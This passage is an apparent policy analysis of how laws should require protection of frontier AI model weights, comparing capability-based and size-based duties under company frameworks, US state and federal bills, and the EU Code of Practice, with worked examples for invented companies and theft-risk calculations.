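OpenAI's equivalent exception allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

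The argument for following capability partly supports these exceptions. If a comparable model is freely available, the theft of another one adds little harm. But if a comparable model is only poorly guarded by a competitor, the public has no access to its weights until someone steals it, and a theft elsewhere would still give the thief something new. A law based on capability could therefore lower the duty when comparable weights are public, but should not do so merely because another company has weak security.

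### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the upper part of its framework for the first time. After several days of tests on Astra, a model still in development, it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. A model reaches that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the day after that conclusion, announces stronger protection and encryption for model weights, isolated test environments, and tighter limits on network access. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

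After the tests, OpenAI's assessment of the model changed, and its security requirements changed within days. The company's size and wealth stayed the same, so a threshold based on revenue or research spending would have left the requirements unchanged.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold for longer. Monitoring the models' behaviour added about 20% to the computing used by the monitored activities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and reported that the large run had restarted four days earlier.

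Protecting weights accounted for only part of this. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, and most of the measures it described were meant to stop its models from acting without permission or helping attackers. The figures are better evidence of how disruptive a new capability rating can be than of what SL4 would cost.

OpenAI also departed from the simplest reading of its own framework, which calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls for Critical models. OpenAI paused only the work that failed its new requirements. It described individual measures but did not match them to a RAND level. A legal duty would need a standard in place before the first model reaches the threshold, or the regulator would have nothing to enforce.

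OpenAI judges the danger of its models by capability but uses training compute to decide which of them the law covers. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union, depends on the compute thresholds in those laws, while OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework does not.

### Anthropic's allowance for smaller developers

Duties based on capability can still take some account of a developer's size. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which developers must analyse their models' risks and argue that the models are safe. It adds in a footnote that these bodies should make an effort to "spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance burden".

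The footnote concerns who has to provide an analysis. It does not recommend a lower security level for a small developer whose model has crossed a threshold. It could excuse Dogwood from providing an analysis of its spelling tutor without changing Birch's duty to protect its weights. The word "unnecessary" supports this reading, since an analysis of Birch's model would be necessary under Anthropic's own thresholds.

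But the allowance could weaken protection indirectly, because a regulator that excuses small developers from analysing their models may never learn that Birch's model is dangerous. A safer arrangement would give every small developer a short screening test and require a full analysis only from those whose models come close to a threshold. Google already does something similar with its own models, using a model's size, origin and scores on general tests to judge whether a new version needs a full assessment. It may do the same for models that are not at the frontier.

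### A duty that follows the copies

Under the equal-harm argument, if a thief gains the same abilities from any usable copy of the weights, everyone who holds a copy owes the same protection, not only the developer. The company policies cannot achieve this by themselves, because they bind only the companies that wrote them. A developer can put security terms in a contract, but it may not have a contract with everyone who later obtains the weights.

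In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for government rules under which developers, companies that host models, businesses that offer them to the public, and users must each secure the systems they control. The proposal is about cybersecurity in general, but dividing responsibility by control would also suit a weight security duty.

A cloud host controls the building, the machines and much of the network, while the developer decides which of its employees may log in and what they may do. If the model requires SL3, the host must meet the parts of SL3 it controls, and the developer must meet the rest. A law would have to assign each measure to one of them, or each might assume the other was responsible.

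Licensees are a harder case. Suppose Alder licenses its model to a hospital that wants to run it on its own machines to keep patient records private. The hospital may be rich and well run but have nobody who has defended a system against industrial spies. If the duty applies to whoever holds a copy of the weights, the hospital would have to match Alder's security or give up its copy. Alder could still offer access over the internet, which would keep the weights on Alder's machines but send the hospital's data outside its own systems.

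Some developers already restrict where their models can run. OpenAI says, in describing its security for partnerships with national governments, that some advanced models may carry risks incompatible with certain deployment environments. A legal duty would turn that commercial judgment into a minimum standard that a developer could not relax to win a customer.

Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, and many are much smaller than the companies whose models they test. If evaluators had to build SL4 facilities before receiving weights, few could afford it, and developers would face less independent scrutiny. Evaluators can usually work through the developer's interface or in its secure facility instead, though they then depend on the company they are examining. OpenAI has said it will recommend security controls to the partners that run higher-risk tests on its models. Recommendations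 may be enough for partners that never hold the weights, but a partner with a copy would need binding requirements.

A size rule leaves its largest gap when a firm fails. If Birch runs out of money, an administrator takes control of its assets and tries to sell them for as much as possible. Its weights may be the most valuable thing it owns. The buyer could be an investment fund or a small company with no AI business, and a rule for large developers would not apply to either. A duty attached to the weights would bind the administrator until the sale and the buyer from then on.

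The interim may be the most dangerous period, because Birch's security staff are likely to leave when their pay stops, and former employees may have both a grievance and detailed knowledge of the systems. A law could require the administrator to keep paying for security ahead of other creditors, move the weights to a protected host, or delete them. Each option would leave less money for the creditors, so the law would have to set the order of priority in advance.

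If the security duty follows each copy of a model, whoever hands over a copy would also have to pass on its security rating, because a hospital or an insolvency administrator cannot be expected to test a model's ability to help make weapons. The developer would need a record of every authorised copy so that it could warn the holders if later tests raised the rating.

Modified copies complicate capability ratings. Google generally treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run, but it tests new versions again when their abilities may have grown. A law could use the same approach. A licensee's altered copy would start with the original's rating, and the licensee would have to report changes that might raise it. Otherwise, a licensee could fine-tune a harmless model on hazardous biological data and create a dangerous one without the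 original developer knowing. A distilled model comes from a new training run, so it would need its own assessment.

### Whether the duty amounts to a ban

Critics can object that a capability duty would, in practice, ban some developers from keeping dangerous models. Birch could not staff SL4, so it could not lawfully keep a model that required that level of security. Only the largest companies could then hold the most capable models, which is the concentration that Appenzeller and Perault fear.

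Astra gives the objection some support. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that the extra computing for monitoring will raise the barrier to building frontier models. However, that cost is a percentage of the computing that a firm monitors, so firms that use less computing pay less. The minimum security team is a greater obstacle to small firms because its size is the same however small the firm is.

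How far the objection applies to Birch depends on the security level lawmakers choose. Birch's model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and none of the three developers recommends SL4 for that ability. Google's SL2+ would be a serious expense for a company of forty people, but Birch could buy much of it from contractors, including mock attacks and out-of-hours monitoring. The duty comes closest to a ban for a small firm whose model can help create new weapons or automate AI research. That firm would have three alternatives to building its own SL4 facility, all with drawbacks.

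A firm could keep its weights with a secure host. If ten firms shared one host and split the estimated $30 million a year for an SL4 team, each would pay $3 million a year, plus its share of the buildings, equipment and the host's profit. Each firm's researchers would have to work through the host's controls and could not copy the weights to another machine for a quick experiment. The firm would still have to vet its own staff, because a secure building does not stop an authorised employee from misusing access.

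Hosting also creates dependence. Google, for example, sells cloud computing and develops its own models, so a small developer might have to entrust its most valuable asset to a competitor. A suitable host may not even exist, since RAND doubted that ordinary cloud services would be enough and Nevo's prototype facilities are only a proposal. If lawmakers required SL4 of small holders before anyone offered SL4 hosting, they would effectively ban them from holding the weights.

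The firm could instead hold a weaker model. It would lose little by doing so if the dangerous ability has nothing to do with its product. A firm that sells legal software can remove hazardous biology from its training data, and its customers will probably never notice. A firm that designs vaccines has a harder choice, because knowledge that helps its customers may also help someone make a weapon. Retraining the model without that knowledge would cost money and might ruin the product.

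A firm that holds a weaker model can still use a stronger one over the internet, but it pays for every use, cannot alter the weights and must accept the owner's restrictions. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, and warned that its safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. A small security company could therefore be unable to rent the abilities it most needs.

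The last alternative is to wait until security becomes cheaper, a host becomes available or other developers publish comparable weights. If each of Birch's forty employees costs $300,000 a year, every month of waiting costs $1 million in pay and overheads. OpenAI could delay part of its work on Astra while it continued to sell other models, but a start-up with one product may have no other income. If Birch waited until comparable weights were public, the security duty would no longer apply, but the company would also lose the advantage that made the model worth building.

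A firm that has already trained the model must store the weights at the required security level while it waits, or delete them and lose what it spent on training, because a thief can take an unreleased model as easily as one on sale. If the firm can foresee that the model will be dangerous, it would do better to choose a host before training begins.

Some firms can't use any of these alternatives because their product depends on having their own copy of a model that needs SL4, no host will take it, and their investors will not fund a delay. For those firms, the duty is a ban while these conditions last. Supporters of grading by capability have to accept that result, and can defend it only by arguing that poorly guarded weights are too dangerous to everyone else. They can reduce the number of firms affected by reserving SL4 for the few abilities that justify it and by making sure secure hosting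 exists before the duty begins.

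## The case for combining the two, and how current laws do it

A weight security law usually contains several duties, and lawmakers can attach a different test to each. On the mixed view, the model's capability determines how well its holder must protect it, and the developer's size determines how much paperwork the developer must file. Birch would have to guard its dangerous model as well as Alder guards an equally dangerous one, but it could send the regulator a much shorter account of its security.

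This split makes sense because the duties have different purposes. Protecting the weights prevents harm to outsiders, and that harm depends on the model. Reports and audits let a regulator check the firm, and the regulator has more to check at a company with 5,000 employees and dozens of models than at one with 40 employees and a single model. Lighter paperwork for small developers also addresses part of Appenzeller and Perault's argument.

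The relief from simpler reports may be small, however, and it helps most where the firm could already afford the security. Suppose Birch spends $600,000 a year on two compliance staff, and simpler reports let it employ only one, saving $300,000. If its model needs SL3, the minimum security team alone would cost about $7.2 million, and the saving is less than 4% of the combined bill. If contractors can provide enough security for $600,000, the saving is a quarter of the bill.

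Firms of any size still need to report the results of a short screening test of the model and give prompt notice of any theft of its weights.

### Requiring both tests, or either

Most laws merge the two tests instead of giving each its own duty, and how they merge them determines which duty applies when the results differ. A size test puts the developer in a light or full tier, and a model test does the same for its model. If a law applies the full duty only when both results are full, the developer gets the lower of the two tiers; if one full result is enough, it gets the higher. The mixed position keeps the results separate, setting protection by the model's tier and paperwork by the developer's.

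Alder scores 2 on both tests and Dogwood scores 1 on both, so the method makes no difference to them. Birch, with *s* = 1 and *m* = 2, gets the light duty if the law requires both tests, the full duty if either is enough, and full protection with light paperwork under the mixed position. Cedar, with *s* = 2 and *m* = 1, also gets the light duty if the law requires both tests, but it gets the full duty if either is enough, even though its shop-writing model is harmless. Under the mixed position, Cedar would need light protection and a large company's paperwork, though a report on a harmless model need not take long.

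### How California came to require both

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a threshold for the model with one for the developer's size. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, gives the definitions. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad, adaptable model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

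Only large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how they manage catastrophic risks. It must include the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only a short transparency report when it releases a model, covering details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It does not have to publish anything about how it protects its weights.

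Lawmakers added the revenue test late. The bill that reached the committee in July 2025 covered anyone who had trained a single model above 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. The committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September lawmakers had raised it to $500 million in a round of changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. In the same round, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

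With a revenue threshold of $100 million, a developer that earns $300 million a year and has trained a model above the compute threshold would have had to publish its security practices. With the threshold at $500 million, it does not, although its model and ability to pay are the same. SL3's minimum team would cost about 2.4% of its revenue, so the burden on start-ups is a poor reason to exempt it.

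A revenue test also takes effect late. If a developer finishes training a model in January 2027 and earns $600 million from it that year, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028. Elm, the invented company with no revenue, would never become one.

Even for the firms it covers, SB 53 doesn't set a level of protection. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework, but the committee notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards. A company could promise SL2 for a model that needs SL4 and comply with the law by keeping that promise. The law mainly makes the promise enforceable, which matters because the companies' own policies leave them so much room to change course. Capability does enter the law, since the framework must define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses those thresholds, and the requirement applies only to developers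 that already meet the compute and revenue tests.

The reporting rule changed more than the revenue test did. The July text made any unauthorised access to a covered model's weights a reportable incident. The September text counts such access only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Copying the weights doesn't in itself injure anyone, so a developer that discovers a theft may not have to report it to the state under this rule until somebody uses the model to hurt people. This gap defeats much of the purpose of reporting, and it is the same for large and small developers.

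The July text also included a provision for developers like Birch. If the Attorney General found that less well-resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the legislature a proposal for dealing with them and could not extend the law to them on its own. Lawmakers later removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, starting by January 1, 2027.

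The July text helps explain why lawmakers use compute and revenue. Under it, the Attorney General was to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Planned compute is simple and known before training, while audited revenue is simple and verifiable by outsiders. A test of dangerous abilities is hard to apply before training because the model does not exist yet.

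### New York, Illinois and Congress

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in The Paypers, a trade publication, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

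Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits address a weakness in California's approach. Requiring them only of large developers is consistent with basing duties on both capability and size, as long as smaller developers must still protect their weights.

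In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again starts at 10^26 operations but adds two higher tiers. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

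The sponsors' announcement, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, justifies the spending test as letting smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Adding a revenue floor undoes part of the test's advantage. Elm spends $1.2 billion a year, so its spending over three years would be more than three times the threshold, but it would stay out of the large tier because it has no revenue. A company that spends $400 million a year and has $20 million a year in revenue would be in that tier.

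The bill's definition of spending includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below $1 billion could move into the large tier by spending more to protect its weights. The effect would be small for most firms, but lawmakers could remove it by leaving security out of the total.

The July text assigns the weight duties in almost the opposite way to the mixed position. Frontier developers of any size would have to report unauthorised access to their weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, whether or not anyone was hurt. That is much better than California's rule. But only large developers would have to publish a framework covering the security of nonpublic weights or undergo annual audits. The mixed position would extend the protection duty to small developers and still require audits only of large ones.

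In July, the FRONTIER Act also required a new Under Secretary of Commerce to issue minimum requirements for those frameworks, including how they treat weight security. That could have produced an actual standard, which California lacks. The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute, covering those developers would require a new act of Congress.

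The bill would also require a large developer to renew its registration by the date it transferred ownership of a frontier model, so the government would learn of the sale. The buyer would not automatically be covered, because the bill's definitions apply to firms that have trained frontier models. For example, an investment fund that bought Birch's weights in a bankruptcy would not take on any duties under the bill by doing so.

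The July bill would have overridden much of the state legislation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the bill's targets. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and they describe it as having no binding federal safety standards.

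Two newer proposals rely more on examining the model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026 (Targeted News Service). Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing system under which an advanced model needs approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

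Approval before release may come months too late to protect a model's weights. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release, but even the earlier test would come after the weights exist. Most of the act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Test | Duty that bears on weights |
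|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a description of how they secure unreleased weights |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A separate tier for large developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
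| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | All frontier developers | 10^26 operations | Report unauthorised access to weights within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Large frontier developers | The same, plus revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Publish, follow and audit a framework that covers weight security |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Review of the model | Obtain approval before release |
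| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier developers | Government testing of the model | Meet government safety standards before internal or external use |

None of the three federal bills is law. An outline that circulated alongside them, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), comes closest to grading protection purely by capability. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models within six months and specify the safeguards for each. Examiners stationed only inside the companies building the most advanced models would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft. The outline makes no allowance for a developer's revenue, but a specialised firm like Birch might never be examined.

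### The European Union's division of labour

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act does not use revenue to decide whether a model needs protection.

The Act allows the presumption to be corrected in either direction. A developer may argue that its model lacks the advanced capabilities that its compute suggests, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Once a model is in the group, its provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

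The Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Commitment 6 of the Code's safety and security chapter covers theft. The developer chooses a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop, taking account of its models' current and expected capabilities. It must then adopt measures that meet the goal, such as keeping a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypting them, and guarding against insiders.

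Small and medium-sized firms, broadly those with fewer than 250 employees and no more than €50 million in annual turnover, may give less detail in their reports to the EU's AI Office. The Code extends this to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, but does not relax Commitment 6 for any of them. It therefore combines the two approaches by basing security duties on the model and the detail of reports on the firm's size.

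The Code lets a developer replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for instance because its organisation or computer systems differ from those the drafters had in mind. Birch could rent a guarded facility where Alder would build one. A developer may also introduce measures in stages as a model grows more capable. Neither provision lets a small firm meet a weaker security objective because of its size.

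However, the developer still chooses its own security goal. Two companies with equally dangerous models could choose different attackers to defend against, and a small company might be tempted to choose weak ones. Equal protection under the Code therefore depends on how closely the AI Office examines those choices. A fixed RAND level for each capability, as in Google's policy, would leave less to argue about.

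### The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This follows from the equal-harm argument, since a thief who can download a better model gains little from stealing a worse one.

The exemption also targets relief for small developers better than a revenue threshold does. Suppose the best downloadable model is nine months behind the leading closed ones. A developer at the frontier would have to protect each new model for about nine months, while one working six months behind would have to do so for about three. Small firms often work behind the leaders, so many would have a short duty or none, but a small firm that built an exceptionally capable model would still have to protect it for longer.

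The word "inferior" is hard to apply because one model can be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose Birch's model scores 80 on a test of hazardous biology, 40 on hacking and 45 on general reasoning, while the best downloadable model scores 50, 70 and 75. The downloadable model has the higher average, 65 against 55. If the AI Office compared averages, Birch's model would be exempt, even though stealing it would give a thief far more help with a biological weapon than any downloadable model would.

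A sounder comparison would assess each ability that could cause serious harm separately and leave out unrelated skills, such as writing sonnets. On the figures above, Birch would have to protect its model because of its biology score, regardless of the other two. General reasoning would count only to the extent that it makes a dangerous ability more useful.

This matters more as developers release open models with hazardous material removed from their training data. Such a model may beat Birch's on almost every general test and still have little information about pathogens. Under a comparison based on overall ability, the open model would then justify weaker protection for Birch's model, even though Birch did not remove hazardous material from its training data.

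If each ability is compared separately, one downloadable model might match Birch's in biology and another might match it in hacking. The Code refers to at least one superior model, which suggests that a single model must be better in both areas. This reading is safer because one model with both abilities may do things that two separate models cannot. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised a similar worry about dangers that arise from combining models. But where a thief could use the two downloadable models in turn, the stricter reading adds very little protection.

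The comparison should also assume that a thief will strip the safeguards from either model. Testing Birch's model with its safeguards and an open model without them would make Birch's look less capable than it would be once stolen.

The argument also has a more basic limit, because a weight security duty covers tampering as well as theft, and better models elsewhere do not reduce the harm from tampering. Suppose a hospital uses an old model to summarise patient records, and an intruder alters the weights so that it leaves out certain drug allergies. Patients would be in danger even if stronger models were available for download. The exemption removes all of Commitment 6, but the reasoning behind it justifies removing only the measures against copying. Other laws on cybersecurity or medical devices may cover the hospital, but the Code would be more consistent if it kept basic protection against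 alteration.

### What each open release does to the duty

Every time a developer publishes a stronger model, the exemption spreads to more closed models. One release can end the duty for many companies, even if the publisher is outside the EU and never signed the Code. The duty is unlikely to return in practice even if the publisher later takes the files down, because nobody can recall the copies.

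This is reasonable because, once a stronger model's weights are public, forcing other companies to guard weaker models would waste money they could spend protecting models still worth stealing. But it also gives some companies a financial stake in how much their rivals publish. A firm paying $30 million a year for an SL4 team would save much of that if someone released the weights of a better model, although it would also lose customers to the free alternative.

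A developer can also end the duty by publishing its own weights. Commitment 6 applies until the weights are publicly available for download or the developer securely deletes them, and SB 53's weight provision covers only unreleased weights. Taken alone, such rules make publication the cheapest way for Birch to stop paying for security, even though it would let anyone who might have stolen the model download it for free. The Code's other commitments are meant to prevent this by requiring a signatory to judge the remaining systemic risk acceptable before it releases a model. A weight security law without a similar check would give developers a financial reason to publish the weights it is meant to protect.

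If thieves post a stolen model on public file-sharing sites, the exemption, read literally, would cover every weaker model in the EU, because the stolen model's weights would be publicly available for download. The equal-harm argument supports that result if the leaked model is easy to find and run, but not if only a few criminals have it. The AI Office would need to decide how widely a leaked model must circulate before it counts as publicly available.

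### Assigning the highest tier that any test indicates

Another proposal is to put a model in the highest tier that any test indicates. If its training compute would put it in the middle tier but a biology test would put it in the top one, the top tier applies. The argument for this is that underprotecting a dangerous model can lead to an irreversible theft, which is worse than wasting money on overprotecting a harmless one.

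Suppose a law uses two tests, each of which misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the law covers only models that both tests flag, it misses 36% of dangerous models and covers 1% of harmless ones. If it covers any model that either test flags, it misses only 4% of dangerous models but covers 19% of harmless ones.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are. In the earlier example, better security for a dangerous model prevented $100 million a year in expected harm at a cost of $20 million, a net gain of $80 million. For a harmless model, the $20 million is wasted. With those figures, the highest-tier rule does better than requiring both tests if more than about one in eight of the models tested is dangerous. Below that share, the false alarms cost more than the rule saves by preventing extra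 thefts.

Assuming that the two tests err independently is also optimistic. A distilled model needs little training compute, and a developer that keeps quiet about it may also avoid a proper evaluation. Both tests could then miss the same model, in which case using two tests would be no better than using one.

A quick, inexpensive appeal would make the highest-tier rule more attractive. The AI Act has a similar process. Either the compute presumption or a designation by the Commission can bring a model under the duty, and the developer can contest the presumption with evidence. If a false alarm lasted three months instead of a year, its cost would fall from $20 million to $5 million, and the rule would be worthwhile when about one model in thirty was dangerous. The developer should have to protect the weights during the appeal, because they could be stolen before it is decided.

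Such a rule should not test for the developer's size, because that would put Cedar's harmless model in the top tier. Lawmakers who use the highest-tier rule would do better to apply it only to evidence about the model, including compute, general benchmarks and tests of dangerous abilities.

### The four holders under SB 53 and the EU Code

Applying these laws to the four invented companies requires assuming how much compute each one used. Birch appears twice below because a model it trained from scratch and one it distilled would fall on different sides of the European threshold. The European column assumes that each company offers its model in the EU and has signed the Code.

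| Holder | Training compute | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | Publish and follow a description of its weight security | Commitment 6 and full reports |
| Birch, trained from scratch | 3 × 10^25 | No duty | Commitment 6, with less detailed reports |
| Birch, distilled | 5 × 10^24 | No duty | No duty unless the Commission designates the model |
| Cedar | 2 × 10^26 | No duty if the model is narrow | No duty if the model is narrow |
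| Dogwood | 10^22 | No duty | No duty |

Cedar's result may be surprising, since it meets both of California's numerical tests. But SB 53 applies only to models that a developer trained on broad data and designed for general output, and the AI Act's rules likewise cover general-purpose models. Cedar's model can only write product descriptions, so it falls outside both sets of rules. If Cedar had trained a general model and used it only for shop descriptions, California would treat it like Alder. The EU would probably exempt Cedar from Commitment 6 because a better model would be available for download, but California has no equivalent exemption.

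California's law covers only Alder. Even if Birch could have afforded a run above 10^26 operations, it would have to provide a transparency report and, after an injury, an incident report, but it would not have to explain how it protects the weights. The public would therefore know the least about Birch, which also has the fewest people watching its systems.

EU rules do better with the version of Birch that trained its own model. Birch would have to choose a security goal suited to a model that can help novices make biological weapons, and its size would spare it only some report-writing. But this holds only if the AI Office compares dangerous abilities separately. If it compared overall ability instead, Birch would be exempt from Commitment 6 altogether once a stronger general model was available to download.

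Neither law automatically covers the distilled model, which would be just as useful to a thief. The Commission could designate it, and an independent scientific panel can alert the AI Office to models that pose systemic risks. But the panel would have to learn what the model can do. Birch has no duty to test the model or report the results, and might not know itself.

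## The weakest-link objection to lighter duties

Both California's law and the EU Code can leave Birch with a dangerous model and no duty to protect it. The weakest-link objection is that this gap also undermines other firms' security. A thief who wants a dangerous model needs only one copy, so Alder's spending on security may do the public little good if Birch guards an equally dangerous model badly.

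### How the smallest effort sets the result

In a weakest-link problem, the smallest contribution to a public good, such as a city's defences, sets the amount for everybody. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed these problems in 1983. Economists had usually assumed that the amount was the sum of all contributions. Hirshleifer also pointed out that sometimes only the largest contribution counts.

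In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian applied this idea to computer security and illustrated it with city walls. The strength of a single wall may depend on the builders' total effort. If the wall's height varies, the city is only as safe as the lowest point. If there are several walls, the city's safety depends on the highest one.

In Varian's model, each member of a group bears a cost *c* for each unit of effort and gains a value *v* if the system does not fail. Each member stops adding effort when another unit would cost more than it is worth. In a weakest-link system, nobody gains by making more effort than the member who makes the least, so the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines everyone's level of effort.

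Suppose Alder and Birch are the only two members, each unit of effort costs $1 million, and the chance that the system holds is *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the lower of their two efforts. Alder would gain $100 million from a secure system and Birch $4 million. Each firm stops adding effort when *v*/(1 + *x*)² equals *c*, where *v* is its gain from a secure system and *c* is the cost of a unit. Alder would therefore buy nine units, for a 90% chance that the system holds, if Birch matched it. But Birch would stop at one, for a 50% chance, so Alder would stop there too, because its other eight units would achieve nothing. The pair would do best at about 6.2 units each, for an 86% chance, but Birch would lose money by going that far.

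In a weakest-link system, a member that cuts its effort can lower the result for itself too, so it has less reason to leave the work to others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest where only the best effort counts. Their experiments strongly confirmed this.

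That is less reassuring for model weights, because it depends on members caring about the shared result, and a start-up may lose little when a stranger misuses its stolen model. Varian's model also has a range of stable outcomes, including one in which nobody makes any effort because nobody else does. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"*, studied groups whose members know only their own costs, as AI developers mostly do. They also found several stable outcomes, and even the best was inefficient.

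Varian's analysis of legal remedies supports a minimum standard. Where security depends on the firms' total effort, it is enough to make the firm that can prevent a failure most cheaply pay for the losses it causes others. In a weakest-link system every firm has to make an effort, but a firm that expects full compensation for its losses has little reason to. Varian therefore recommends a standard of due care, under which a firm pays for the others' losses only if it fell short of the standard. For weight security, regulators would also have to check compliance before a theft, because Birch could never pay for billions of dollars of harm.

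### The chance of at least one theft

A strict weakest-link model leaves something out, since thieves may rob Alder even if Birch is an easier target. A probability calculation can include every holder. If each holder *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

The product is the chance that no weights are stolen from any holder during the year. The formula assumes that thefts are independent, meaning that a theft from one holder doesn't change the chance of a theft from another.

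The figures below are invented. All the holders have equally dangerous models.

| Holders | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Five large holders at 2% each | 9.6% |
| The same five, plus a small holder at 30% | 36.7% |
| The large holders cut to 1% each, the small one still at 30% | 33.4% |
| All six at 2% each | 11.4% |

Adding the small firm nearly quadruples the total risk. Halving the risk at each of the five large firms then cuts the total by only 3.3 percentage points, while bringing the small firm up to their standard cuts it by about 25. Even perfect security at the large firms would leave a 30% risk.

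The small holder matters so much mainly because it has more risk to remove. It can cut its risk by 28 percentage points just by matching the others, while a large firm can cut only two. Each point cut at the small holder also lowers the total risk by 0.90 points, compared with 0.65 at a large firm. The early cuts are also likely to be cheaper, since a firm with weak security can start by renting basic measures.

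Real thefts would not be independent. Several holders may use the same cloud provider or the same flawed software, so their thefts would tend to happen together. A thief who already has one model may also stop looking for another. These possibilities have a limited effect on the answer. If the thefts overlapped as much as possible, the chance of at least one theft in a year among the five large holders and the small one would be 30%, the largest single risk. If no two ever happened in the same year, it would be 40%, the sum of the risks. If all six holders had a 2% risk, the range would be 2% to 12%.

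The result is more sensitive to the 30%, and nobody appears to have measured a figure like it for any real holder. A holder's yearly risk depends on how often thieves make a serious attempt and how often they succeed. If Birch were obscure and thieves tried to rob it only once in twenty years, but succeeded 60% of the time, its yearly risk would be 3%. The total would then be 12.3%, barely above the 11.4% for six well-guarded firms.

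But even that small difference may be too large to justify an exemption. With the earlier figures of $10 billion in harm from a theft and $20 million a year for security, an exemption is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a theft by less than 0.2 percentage points. Exempting the obscure Birch would raise it by 0.9 points, adding about $90 million in expected harm to save $20 million.

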